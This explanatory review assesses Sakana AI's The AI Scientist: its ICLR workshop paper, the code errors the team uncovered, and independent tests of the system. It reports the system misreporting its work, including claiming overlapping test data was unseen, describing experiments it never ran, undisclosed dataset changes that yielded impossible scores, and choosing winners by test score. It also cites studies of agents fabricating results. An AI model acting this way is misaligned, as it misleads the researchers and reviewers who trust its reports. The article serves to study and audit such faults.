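Lu and colleagues also base their forecast on a 2025 finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. They infer that many of the system's problems with writing and debugging code "may be resolved in the near term". They add that other weaknesses, including confident false statements, could persist, and that it is unclear whether AI can make great conceptual leaps.

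The finding comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which that predicted chance is 50%.

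The Nature article describes these as tasks that AI can "reliably" complete, which is too strong for a 50% success rate. METR also calculates an 80% time horizon, which is shorter but has grown at a similar rate.

Seven months was already a slow estimate for recent models when the article came out. In January 2026, METR (2026) updated its tasks and calculated a doubling time of 196 days, or a little over six months, for 2019 to 2025. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Over 18 months, the length of tasks would grow about 7-fold with a doubling time of 196 days, 18-fold with 131 days and 71-fold with 89 days.

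On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 had a time horizon of 75 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model that Anthropic released six months later, reached 289 minutes.

The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

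By 2026 METR's tasks were also becoming too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer tests, which included longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR had the models design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff considered none useful.

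Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons are much shorter in real research than benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates he derived from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

AI is improving at coding faster than Lu and colleagues assumed, which supports their prediction about debugging. This improvement is less relevant to the coding errors that weakened the workshop paper, because those errors did not crash the program.

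### What happened with the models of 2026

The most direct way to extend the chart would be to run the same software on the same three ideas with 2026 models, then have people score the papers without knowing which model wrote them. Sakana AI's October 2026 successor cannot replace this test because it uses different software as well as different models.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) came closest to a rerun in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* They gave 15 research proposals to both versions of The AI Scientist and to two other systems, CycleResearcher and Data-to-Paper. GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude then scored the 60 resulting papers from 1 to 5. The four systems averaged between 1.00 and 1.87, while papers by FARS, a commercial system, averaged between 2.14 and 2.47.

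FARS had an advantage because its developer had published the 15 proposals. The study also compares research systems with each other, so it does not show how much The AI Scientist gains from a newer model. But the low scores suggest that stricter or more recent AI reviewers do not readily give its papers high scores.

Papers on other systems report higher scores. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system whose papers meet the acceptance threshold of leading AI conferences but fall short of the papers those conferences select as "spotlights". This evaluation also relies on an automated reviewer, paperreview.ai. In *OmniScientist* (2026), the choice among leading models made little difference: the system scored 6.3 with Claude and about the same with the Chinese models GLM and Kimi, although the models did not all work on the same projects. Either the software makes up for differences between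 the models or the scoring is too coarse to detect them.

*Scientist World* (2026) avoids much of the problem by measuring whether a model's research method works. The models start from a published paper's problem and either improve an existing method or invent one without seeing the paper's solution. They beat the benchmark creators' reproduction of the paper's method in 84% of attempts to improve a method and 74% of attempts to invent one. Separate ratings of the research put the models in nearly the same order as the measured results, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 is a perfect match). Judgements of quality can therefore track real performance, at least on tasks with measurable outcomes.

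The newest model was not always the best. Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, took the top two places for inventing methods, but Fable 5 came first for improving them.

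## The test at an ICLR workshop

The scores in the previous section all came from a language model. To see how human reviewers would judge the system's work, Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to the "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshop at ICLR 2025. They compare this to a Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if people cannot tell its answers from a person's. The comparison is loose, because the reviewers had to judge the papers' quality rather than guess who wrote them.

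### Three papers among 43

The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including three by The AI Scientist. The team and the organizers agreed on three to avoid overburdening the reviewers, and the team did not submit papers anywhere else.

Reviewers knew beforehand that some submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers. They learned the details of the experiment only after they had finished. This arrangement was fair to the reviewers, but it may have influenced the scores. A reviewer who suspects that a paper is machine-written may judge it more harshly, or may make allowances out of curiosity. Reviewers who strongly disliked the idea could also opt out, so those who stayed may have been more tolerant than average.

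UBC's ethics board, ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organizers had approved the experiment. As agreed, all three papers were withdrawn whatever their scores, which kept them off the public pages of OpenReview, the website where ICLR posts its submissions and reviews.

### How people chose the papers

The team first gave the system the theme from the workshop's website. The system produced about twenty ideas, all on core topics in machine learning. The team wanted more applied ideas, so they changed the prompt to ask for uses of deep learning in fields such as finance, psychology, agriculture and public health. The system then produced about twenty more.

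The team picked three of these forty or so ideas, two from the first batch and one from the second. Yamada and colleagues write that they looked for a good fit with the workshop, potential interest and three distinct research directions. For each idea, they submitted the best paper from several complete runs, without editing the code, results, figures or text.

Yamada and colleagues call this "meta-selection" and argue that it does not contribute to the science. They compare it to a professor deciding which of many students' papers are ready to submit. They write that the system would have produced similar papers anyway with enough runs, and that they could have skipped the selection by sending everything to peer review. They also say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes review, not how often it does.

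People chose which papers to submit but wrote none of the sentences in them, so the selection does not undermine the claim that the system wrote the papers. But it greatly affects how much the result shows about the system's ability. Suppose each run had a 5% chance of producing a paper the workshop would accept. Three papers picked at random would include at least one acceptable paper only 14% of the time. Twenty runs would produce at least one 64% of the time, and a careful reader could then find it. The system would be equally good in both cases, but the second experiment would look far more successful.

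The professor comparison also weakens the team's case. A professor who submits the best of twenty student papers has shown that the group, including the professor's judgement, can produce a good paper. Sending every paper to the workshop would have removed the team's judgement, but the reviewers would have had to do the sorting, and the acceptance rate would have shown how good a typical paper was.

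However, the selection was not very effective. Lu and colleagues list correct formatting among their criteria, yet two of the three papers went to the reviewers with question marks where citations should have been. The team may have been careless, or the other versions may have been worse. They had also decided to submit only one paper per idea, so they could not replace a weak paper with a second one on a better idea.

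### Older models than the Nature article lists

The newer models listed in the Methods section of the Nature article did not write the workshop papers. The submission deadline was 6 February 2025, before OpenAI released o3 in April and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May.

Yamada and colleagues report that the team instead used GPT-4o, o1 and the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So the only evidence from outside reviewers in the Nature article comes from a system that used models from 2024. The newer set-up may well write better papers, but the team's only evidence for this is the Automated Reviewer's scores.

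### A penalty on change

For the workshop paper, the system trained an LSTM to work out arithmetic expressions such as 3+4, with a penalty on changes in its hidden state (its running summary of the symbols so far). The paper gives the penalty as

L_comp = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ ‖h(t+1) − h(t)‖²

Here T is the number of symbols, h(t) is the hidden state after symbol t, and the sum runs over each pair of neighbouring symbols. For 3+4 there are two such pairs, 3 with + and + with 4. The more the hidden state changes from one symbol to the next, the larger the penalty. Training then minimizes

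L_total = L_main + λ × L_comp

where L_main is the average squared difference between the network's answer and the right one, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The system wrote that the penalty would encourage "additive representations", which it described as a simple form of compositionality.

Each network trained for 30 passes through 1,000 expressions. A test answer counted as correct if it was within 0.5 of the true value. Without the penalty, the network got about 84% of the test expressions right. Raising λ reduced L_comp, as intended, but did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. In further experiments, the system varied the set of operators, the size of the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each symbol) and the type of network. It concluded that such a penalty may not be enough to produce compositional generalization.

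### What the reviewers wrote

Two of the three reviewers let the team publish their reviews, and the third did not reply to the request. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7, with a confidence of 4 out of 5, found the idea interesting and praised the experiments for showing why the penalty did not work.

One of the two reviewers who gave the paper a 6 wrote just two paragraphs, mainly praising its fit with the workshop. This reviewer chose a confidence of 2, the option for someone who may well have misunderstood important parts of the paper. This 6 is therefore weak evidence that the paper was sound.

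According to Yamada and colleagues, all three reviewers wanted a better explanation of why penalizing changes in the hidden state should help. This was a good criticism, because an LSTM has to change its hidden state to record a new symbol. The reviewers also asked for tests on other tasks and other types of network. The appendix already included comparisons with a simpler recurrent network and with an attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more than others. The reviewers seem to have overlooked these comparisons or found them insufficient.

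The score of 7 was also based partly on a misunderstanding. The reviewer believed that the system had tested expressions of different lengths, and considered it an important insight that "operator complexity" limits what the network can learn. But the code that Yamada and colleagues reproduce only generates expressions with two digits and one operator. It makes expressions more complex by adding more kinds of operator to choose from, not by making them longer. The reviewer could hardly have known this, because the system had described "varying numbers of operators" and even nesting.

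### What the team found in the code

The team's most serious finding was the overlap between the training and test data, because the system had written that the 200 test expressions were "not seen during training". The 57% estimate of the overlap, averaged over ten new copies of the data, is too low because it seems to count each repeated test expression only once.

This changes what the 84% accuracy means. Nine digits give 81 possible pairs for each operator, or 324 expressions with all four operators. After 1,000 random draws, only about one test expression in 22 would be new, or about one in 500 with two operators. The network got 16% of the test expressions wrong, so most of its errors must have been on expressions in its training set. It had not finished learning its training examples, which is a different problem from failing to generalize.

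The team's other checks fit this explanation. Larger embeddings improved accuracy, although the system had written that they did not consistently help. Adding attention raised accuracy to 100%, from about 85% for the plain LSTM, but the system called the two results similar and took this as a sign of "deeper architectural limitations". This was the paper's worst misreading of a figure, because the plot showed that changing the architecture had removed the errors on this task.

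The team then repeated the comparison with numbers from 10 to 19 instead of 1 to 9. Accuracy fell to 56% with attention and to 0% without it. They concluded that the original task had been too easy for the network with attention.

The penalty in the code also acted on the embeddings instead of the hidden states. It is zero only if every digit and operator has the same embedding, in which case the network could not tell a 3 from a 7. The network can also reduce the penalty by making all the embeddings smaller, without learning anything about composition. A falling L_comp therefore did not mean that the network was becoming more compositional, although the system wrote that it did.

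Another discrepancy is that the formula adds up the squared differences across all the numbers in a vector, while the code averages them. With 64 numbers per vector, a λ of 0.1 in the code is equivalent to about 0.0016 in the formula, so anyone reproducing the experiment from the formula would have to use the smaller value.

The remaining errors were smaller. The system credited the LSTM to a textbook instead of its inventors. It also listed λ values of 0.3 and 0.7, which it had not tested, and left out a value it had tested. One caption described a graph of rising loss as a fall in accuracy, but in this experiment the loss can rise simply because the answers get bigger. Two digits add up to at most 18 but multiply to as much as 81.

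Despite all this, Yamada and colleagues called the paper "technically sound" and a borderline accept for the workshop, which is too generous. The paper's question was whether the penalty helps a network with new combinations, but the experiment had almost no new combinations and used a different penalty. The negative result is therefore almost no evidence for or against the hypothesis.

### The two papers that failed

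The table shows how the reviewers and the team scored the three papers. Sakana AI's GitHub page for the experiment lists all nine workshop scores.

| Paper | Workshop reviewers | Average | Team's score for a workshop | Team's score for a conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 | 5 | 4 |
| Pest detection | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 | 3 | 2 |
| Label noise | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 2 |

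The label-noise paper asked how wrong labels in the training data affect a network's calibration. A network is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, a program sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, then compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

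Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total. The team tested the system's code for this formula and found that it worked. The system trained image classifiers on three standard datasets, with wrong labels that were either random or followed a pattern. The patterned errors harmed calibration more, and the team considered this finding consistent across the datasets.

The paper's writing was weaker than its experiment. The system reported an accuracy of about 85% without wrong labels, but its own plot showed 75%. It also reported a calibration error of up to 0.35, but the plot showed no more than 0.24. It wrote that it had trained for 100 passes through the data, but the code used 20 or 30. It discussed a correction method that it had never run and results on a fourth dataset that it did not show. In the appendix, it wrote that it had left out one set of diagrams for lack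 of space, although the four-page limit did not apply there.

The reviewers noticed much of this without seeing the code. One could not connect the paper's main claim to its evidence and was "absolutely certain" that it should be rejected. Another noticed the missing references and unreadable figures and said the paper was "in a late draft status and not review ready".

The pest-detection paper was the only applied project. The system took an image classifier that other researchers had trained on everyday photographs and trained it further to recognize crop pests and diseases. It then blurred and shifted the test images and changed their brightness to imitate farm conditions. It measured robustness by dividing accuracy on the altered images by accuracy on the normal ones. This ratio can be misleading, since a network that gets 10% right on both sets of images has a perfect score.

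The system also reported "multi-dataset training" with satellite images, medical images and a general image collection, but it had trained a separate network on each and then drawn conclusions about pests from the results. The team found that an earlier version of the code did train one network on all three datasets but failed to run. The system kept a simpler version that ran without errors, and still described the experiment as multi-dataset training. The paper also gave the size of the pest dataset as 25,126 images, although the team had cut it to about 2,500.

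Two reviewers rejected this paper. One objected that the system drew conclusions about real farms without testing anything on one. The other recommended a major revision with real data in place of altered images. The third reviewer gave it a 7, "good paper, accept", which was also the successful paper's highest score. The team gave it 3 out of 10. With three reviewers per paper and scores as far apart as 3 and 7, chance plays a large part in whether a paper clears the threshold.

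### High scores without a final decision

The claim that the system "passed peer review" refers to the average score of 6.33. According to Sakana AI, the organizers did no meta-review, because they already knew the team would withdraw the paper. The workshop therefore never made a final decision to accept it.

The paper would probably have been accepted. Its score ranked about 19th out of 43 submissions, roughly the top 45%, and a workshop that accepts 70% would take about 30. The organizers also thought they would have accepted it. They were not entirely neutral, because they had agreed to cooperate with the experiment, but the ranking supports their view.

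A meta-review would also probably not have uncovered the main problems. An organizer who read the paper and its three favorable reviews would have had little reason to doubt that the test expressions were new. The team found the overlap by examining the code. The lack of a meta-review is a good reason not to call the paper "accepted", but the paper did receive positive reviews.

The team's wording varies. In the Nature abstract, Lu and colleagues write that the paper passed "the first round of peer review", which is accurate. Elsewhere in the article, they write that it passed "a standard scientific peer-review process", and a caption describes it as accepted. TechCrunch's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review* (2025) took the reasonable middle position that the claim "isn't necessarily untrue" but needs caveats.

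### One in three at a workshop that accepts 70%

One of the three papers was accepted, a rate less than half the workshop's usual 70%, but the gap could be due to chance. If each paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, at most one would be accepted about 22% of the time. The result is statistically compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

Human researchers also choose which papers to submit, so the team's selection does not by itself make the comparison with them unfair. But few of them write several complete versions of a paper and submit the best one.

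Jodi Schneider, an information scientist, was unimpressed by the success rate. Scientific American quotes her asking whether a mediocre graduate student would get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%, and answering, "Sure!" Jeff Clune told the magazine that the papers were "okay but not great", and that some of the ideas seemed truly creative but the system had trouble carrying them out.

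Schneider's comparison may even be too generous to the system. A mediocre student who submits a flawed paper can usually explain what the code did and can learn from the reviews. The AI Scientist's work ended when it produced the PDF, and the team had to review the code themselves to discover that the penalty acted on the embeddings.

The workshop's theme may have helped as well. Sakana AI chose the workshop partly for its breadth, since most workshops concentrate on a single topic. The company also defends choosing a venue for negative results, rightly arguing, as many scientists have, that science suffers when researchers publish only their successes. But a negative result is useful only if the experiment tested the method properly. A method that does nothing because of a mistake in the code produces the same flat graph as a method that was tested properly and failed. At most venues a paper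 needs to report an improvement, which an author with this kind of mistake would usually not have, but at a workshop for negative results the flat graph can be mistaken for a finding.

### Who was first

Sakana AI wrote in its announcement that, to its knowledge, this was the first fully AI-generated paper to pass the same peer review that human scientists go through. Two other companies were making similar claims about the same conference.

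The start-up Autoscience Institute had announced its system, Carl, on 3 March 2025. AI News (2025) reported that day that ICLR's Tiny Papers track, which takes very short papers, had accepted Carl's work. R&D World (2025) first covered Sakana AI's result without mentioning Carl, then added a note on 17 March that Autoscience claimed to have done the same earlier. A third company, Intology, also announced that ICLR workshops had accepted papers by its system, Zochi.

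Autoscience has a good case on several points. Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically…*, reports the company's argument that three of Carl's four papers were accepted, compared with one of three for Sakana AI, and that they also passed a meta-review. The company added that it had submitted to standard workshops, not to a niche venue for negative results. An ICLR workshop later accepted a full-length paper by Carl on using a language model's early internal representations to predict whether it will refuse a request. Autoscience says people edited only the paper's citations and formatting.

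Sakana AI replied in a footnote to its announcement. The footnote discusses an unnamed group that had submitted to the Tiny Papers track, a description that fits Autoscience. The group said people had to write the related work section, polish the language and correct the citations and formatting. Sakana AI adds that the reviewers recommended rejection on average, but that the track accepted the papers because it aims to be inclusive. This casts doubt on Autoscience's description of its venues as standard workshops, at least for the early papers.

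Zochi's strongest result came later, when Intology announced that the system had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. The main proceedings are much more selective than any workshop. Scientific American notes that people verified the results before submission and handled the communication with reviewers, so the process was not fully automatic.

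In TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025), an ICLR spokesperson confirmed that Sakana AI had informed the conference's leaders beforehand and that Autoscience and Intology had not. Several academics criticized the two companies for using unpaid reviewers in this way. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) confirms that Carl's reviewers did not know an AI system was involved. This helped as a test of the papers, because the reviewers had no reason to watch for machine-written work, but it meant experimenting on people without asking them.

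Carl was probably the first AI system to get papers through peer review at an ICLR workshop, though people wrote or corrected part of the text. Sakana AI has a narrower claim, that its paper is the earliest known with no human-written text to score above the threshold at a regular workshop. People picked that paper from a larger set, and the workshop never formally accepted it. Both descriptions rely on what the companies have disclosed about their own involvement, and Sakana AI has disclosed more, including the code and the annotated papers.

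The Nature article claims less than the announcement did. Lu and colleagues call the workshop paper "an example" of a fully AI-generated paper passing peer review. The Vector Institute was still calling the paper "the first instance" in July 2026.

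## Independent tests of the papers' quality

The workshop's reviewers read three papers, all picked by the team. Other researchers have run the public code and examined all its output, including the failures.

### Twelve ideas about greener recommendations

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested the template-based version. Baumgart, a third-year bachelor's student with strong Python skills and basic knowledge of machine learning, installed the system and ran the experiments.

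The topic was reducing the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. The template trained a simple algorithm on MovieLens-100k, a standard collection of film ratings, and measured how far its predicted ratings were from the real ones. The researchers used GPT-4o as the language model. They supplied two example ideas, and the system added ten more.

The AI Scientist classified all twelve ideas as novel. One of its own was micro-batching, a known technique for training on small groups of examples. One of the researchers' two sample ideas, adaptive learning rates, was also old, and they had included it only to show the direction they wanted. The other was e-fold cross-validation, which saves energy by limiting how often a model is retrained for testing. Earlier papers use that exact name and are listed on Semantic Scholar, so different wording cannot explain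 why the system missed them. It did not cite them in the finished paper either.

Five of the twelve experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors. This is close to the team's own 2024 results, in which about half of the ideas that passed GPT-4o's novelty check failed in the experiments, as did 43% of Claude's.

The other seven ideas led to papers of six to eight pages, with a median of five references. Only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later. Four papers had missing or misplaced figures, repeated material or unfinished sections, including one that still contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Four had wrong or invented numbers.

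Some conclusions were also wrong. One paper presented an algorithm as energy-efficient because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although it used more memory. The e-fold paper reported that e-fold did better than the standard method, which the system had not rerun for comparison. By design, e-fold can save energy but cannot outperform the standard method.

*AI Scientist in Practice* (2025), a reproduction that Beel's research group hosts on its website, describes five more papers. Each cited four to seven sources, all from before 2019. Beel and his co-authors had used only one topic, one dataset and one language model, so their exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

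### Poor work, produced quickly

Beel and colleagues compared the papers' quality to "that of an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". They thought that reputable conferences would probably reject the papers, but that a student might pass a course with one if the instructor did not check the code.

They were much more impressed by the speed and cost. GPT-4o fees came to $42, or $6 per paper, and they considered Sakana AI's figure of about $15 realistic for more complex experiments. People spent 15 hours writing the template and about 10 hours thinking up example ideas, reading the output and refining the results. That is roughly 3.5 hours per paper, or a little over four with the five hours of installation included.

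The researchers did not time anyone, but they estimated that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to produce a similarly poor paper, and an experienced researcher 10 to 20. By that estimate, the system was 3 to 11 times as fast as a human.

Even so, they called the system a significant leap forward and expected later versions to overcome its faults. The journal SIGIR Forum published the study in June 2025 as *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, with a new subtitle, "Bold Claims, Mixed Results, and a Promising Future?"

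### What the template-free version fixes

The template-free version, released after this test, addresses several of the faults. The last column of the table lists problems that remain, drawn mostly from the workshop papers and the team's own analysis.

| Fault in the 2025 test | Change in the template-free version | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A person had to write the template | The system writes its own starting code | People still had to fetch the crop-pest images |
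| Coding errors ended 5 of 12 experiments | The search can repair a failed node or try another branch | Some runs still produce no usable paper |
| Only one small dataset | The tuning stage requires at least two datasets | The workshop paper used only simple generated arithmetic |
| No measure of uncertainty | The system repeats the best experiment with new random seeds | A repeat run copies any mistake in the code |
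| Missing or repeated figures | A vision-language model checks the figures | Some papers still contain duplicates |
| Known ideas classified as novel | The system searches the literature while forming the idea | The idea behind the workshop paper left out a closely related 2023 study |
| Few references | None: both versions search for up to 20 rounds | The workshop paper had eight references |
| Wrong numbers | A script draws the figures from saved results | The label-noise paper reported 85% accuracy where its plot showed 75% |

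The new version handles faults that software can detect, such as a crash or a missing figure, better than faults that take an understanding of the experiment or the literature to recognize.

### Testing for faults that a paper can hide

In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University looked for four faults that may not show in a finished paper. They tested the template-free version of The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, a research system from the chip company AMD and Johns Hopkins University. They replaced The AI Scientist's coding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with OpenAI's o3-mini because Anthropic was retiring the Claude model. Their results may therefore not apply to the newer set-up in the Nature article.

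The researchers invented a puzzle so that no language model could have seen the answers in its training data. Each example is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects it. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Each system had to develop a method for learning the rule from examples, test the method and write a paper.

In their 2025 preprint, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested whether the systems favored easy datasets. They gave each system 20 versions of the puzzle, from very easy to very hard, under random names, and had it choose four. Each version was listed with the best accuracy so far, which was higher for the easier ones. The AI Scientist generated 1,000 ideas, 350 of which named their datasets. Of its choices, 47.1% came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 20% for an even spread. When the researchers removed the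 accuracy figures, the choices were nearly even. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list 82.4% of the time.

This is only weak evidence of cherry-picking. The prompt called for datasets that "align with your algorithm's strengths", which encourages an easy choice. A dataset with a high best score is also harder to improve on, so choosing one is not an obvious way to make the results look good.

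To test for data leakage (using the test set's answers in training), the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had trained on the test answers. The researchers found no leakage in either system. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported a score above the limit, including three of 100% and one of 97.5%. It had used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, and did not always disclose this in the paper. Sakana AI did not respond to Undark's request for comment for an article that covered these results.

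For selective reporting, the researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes:

Shape-weighted accuracy = Σ (sᵢ × cᵢ) / Σ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the number of different shapes in row i, and cᵢ is 1 if the program classified the row correctly and 0 if it did not. The other measure counts colors instead of shapes. The researchers then mislabeled some test examples so that one measure came out lower than the other. A system that was cherry-picking would report only the higher one. In 40 runs, The AI Scientist reported both measures 22 times, neither measure 16 times, and only the shape measure twice. When it reported neither, it gave something else, such as the training loss. In the two runs where it reported only the shape measure, that measure was the lower one, so the system was not cherry-picking.

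### Choosing the winner by its test score

The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiment to develop or report. Researchers are supposed to use validation data to choose between methods, and use the test set only once, at the end. Suppose ten methods all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tries each on 1,000 test examples. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 82% on average, so reporting only that result would overstate the method's accuracy by about two points.

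Luo and colleagues picked five experiments from each of 20 projects, choosing ones that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They gave these to the part of the system that selects the best experiment. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged. A system that did not use test scores would make the same choices both times.

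| Choice | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, reversed test scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

This happens because both systems give the test results to the language model that chooses experiments. A developer could withhold the results, but the model might then choose worse experiments for other reasons.

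The reversed scores are an extreme case. In ordinary research, a method that does well on validation data usually does well on the test set too, so the fault will more often exaggerate a decent method's score than select a terrible method. But the template-free version can try dozens of variants for each paper, and the exaggeration can grow with the number of variants.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tests whether research agents fabricate or misrepresent results when they are under pressure to finish a task but should admit that they can't. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34.2% of the benchmark's 231 runs ended in failure or flawed output. The scenarios were designed as traps, so this figure is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary research.

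### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect these faults. They assembled a set of projects, half with a fault and half without, and gave the model rules for what to look for. They tested for the four original faults and for undisclosed changes to the dataset. Some faults had occurred naturally, but the researchers inserted those that were rare or absent in the systems' own work.

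The model was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the finished paper, barely better than chance, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that it caught roughly a third of the faults from the paper alone and nearly four fifths with the logs and code, which also led to fewer false alarms.

The logs matter because the final code often doesn't show what the system tried and abandoned. An auditor who reads only the code for the winning experiment can see that the experiment used the right data, but not that 30 others did worse on the same test set.

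The 81.5% is probably higher than an auditor would achieve in practice. The model was told which kinds of fault to look for, and Luo and colleagues caution that their method may miss other kinds. If only one paper in ten had a fault, most of the papers the model flagged would have no fault. The model would still be useful for choosing which papers a person should examine closely.

### Five systems and three AI judges

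The AI Scientist scored very low in Ravideshik and Kejriwal's 2026 benchmark. Gemini and Claude gave every paper from both versions 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score. GPT-5.4 gave the older, template-based version an average of 1.87 and the template-free version 1.67. The difference is only three points in total over 15 papers, too little to conclude that the older version is better.

The two rival systems in the test did about as badly. CycleResearcher, which pairs a model that writes papers with one that reviews them, also got only 1s from Gemini and Claude. Data-to-Paper, which starts from a dataset and looks for patterns in it, got a single 2. Only FARS, the commercial system behind the 15 proposals, did better.

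The study's design put The AI Scientist at a disadvantage. All four systems that Ravideshik and Kejriwal ran used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, while FARS had access to 160 graphics processors. Both versions of The AI Scientist also wrote three papers for each proposal, which the researchers had a language model merge into one. The judges therefore never scored The AI Scientist's original papers, and merging three separate studies could easily make a paper less coherent.

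The judges' comments are more informative than their scores. One proposal was about how AI judges of web-browsing agents may be misled by the agents' own account of their reasoning. The idea was to have a judge assess each agent with and without that account, then examine the cases where its verdicts differed. FARS described this in enough detail for someone else to do it, but neither version of The AI Scientist explained how its method would work.

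Ravideshik and Kejriwal take the close agreement between Gemini and Claude, a rank correlation of 0.907 across all 75 papers, as a sign that the judges' scores are reliable. But both judges gave a 1 to almost every paper that was not by FARS, so the correlation mainly shows that they could tell FARS papers from the rest. Among the 15 FARS papers, the correlation between their published scores is only about 0.2. GPT-5.4's correlation with each of the other judges was about 0.32 across all the papers.

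An AI reviewer that reads only the paper also cannot tell whether the experiments took place. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes another research system, points out that such a reviewer could not detect even a complete set of invented ablations. In BadScientist, an experiment cited by Liu and colleagues, agents wrote papers without running real experiments, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of the papers.

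### Which faults peer review would catch

In the Nature article, Lu and colleagues list several faults: naive or underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea, weak methods, coding errors, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. The outside tests found most of these. The list does not include choosing a winner by its test score or changing a dataset without disclosing it, either of which can make a result look better than it is.

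The table sorts the faults by what a reviewer would need to find them.

| Fault | What a reviewer needs | Example | Would ordinary peer review catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished sections, repeated figures, missing references | The paper | "Conclusions Here" | Usually |
| Naive idea or poorly explained method | The paper | The web-agent papers | Often |
| Text that contradicts the paper's own results | The paper and a careful reading | A plot of 100% accuracy described as similar to one of about 85% | Sometimes |
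| Known idea presented as new, or a wrong citation | Knowledge of earlier work | E-fold cross-validation | Only if the reviewer knows that work |
| Code that does not test the idea | The code | The penalty on embeddings | Rarely |
| Overlapping training and test data | The code or data | The workshop paper's arithmetic | Rarely |
| Undisclosed change of dataset | The code and logs | Impossible scores of 100% | Rarely |
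| Winner chosen by test score | The logs | The reversed-score test | Almost never |

The last column is a judgement, but the workshop reviews support much of it. Reviewers noticed missing references and unreadable figures, and all three reviewers of the successful paper asked for a better explanation of its method. None of the published reviews mentioned the data overlap or the misplaced penalty, which the team found by reading the code.

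A 100% score also gives reviewers little warning. Luo and colleagues knew it was impossible because they had mislabeled the test examples themselves, but it would look like success on an easy task to a reviewer who didn't know about the mislabeling.

Beel and colleagues found that the 2024 version of the Automated Reviewer rejected all seven of their AI-generated papers but missed the repeated text, unfinished sections and flawed results in them. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted, so a rejection was weak evidence that a paper was poor.

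Other research systems have similar faults. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, written by the developers of one such system, describes its tendency to declare success despite obvious failures. Only one of their four ideas led to a published paper.

None of these studies audited human-written papers in the same way, so they cannot show that The AI Scientist makes hidden errors more often than people do. Human researchers also leak test data and report only their best results, and most reviewers never see the researchers' logs. But a reviewer can ask a human author how many versions they tried, whereas with The AI Scientist someone has to check the logs, if whoever ran the system kept them.

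## How the system and its authors' claims changed from 2024 to 2026

The team behind The AI Scientist had already reported many of the faults that outside researchers found. It has published three main accounts of the system: a preprint in August 2024, a technical report in April 2025 and the Nature article in March 2026. The system improved between accounts, but some claims became more modest. The team made its boldest claim about the quality of the system's papers in the first account and had dropped it by the second.

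### The claims of August 2024

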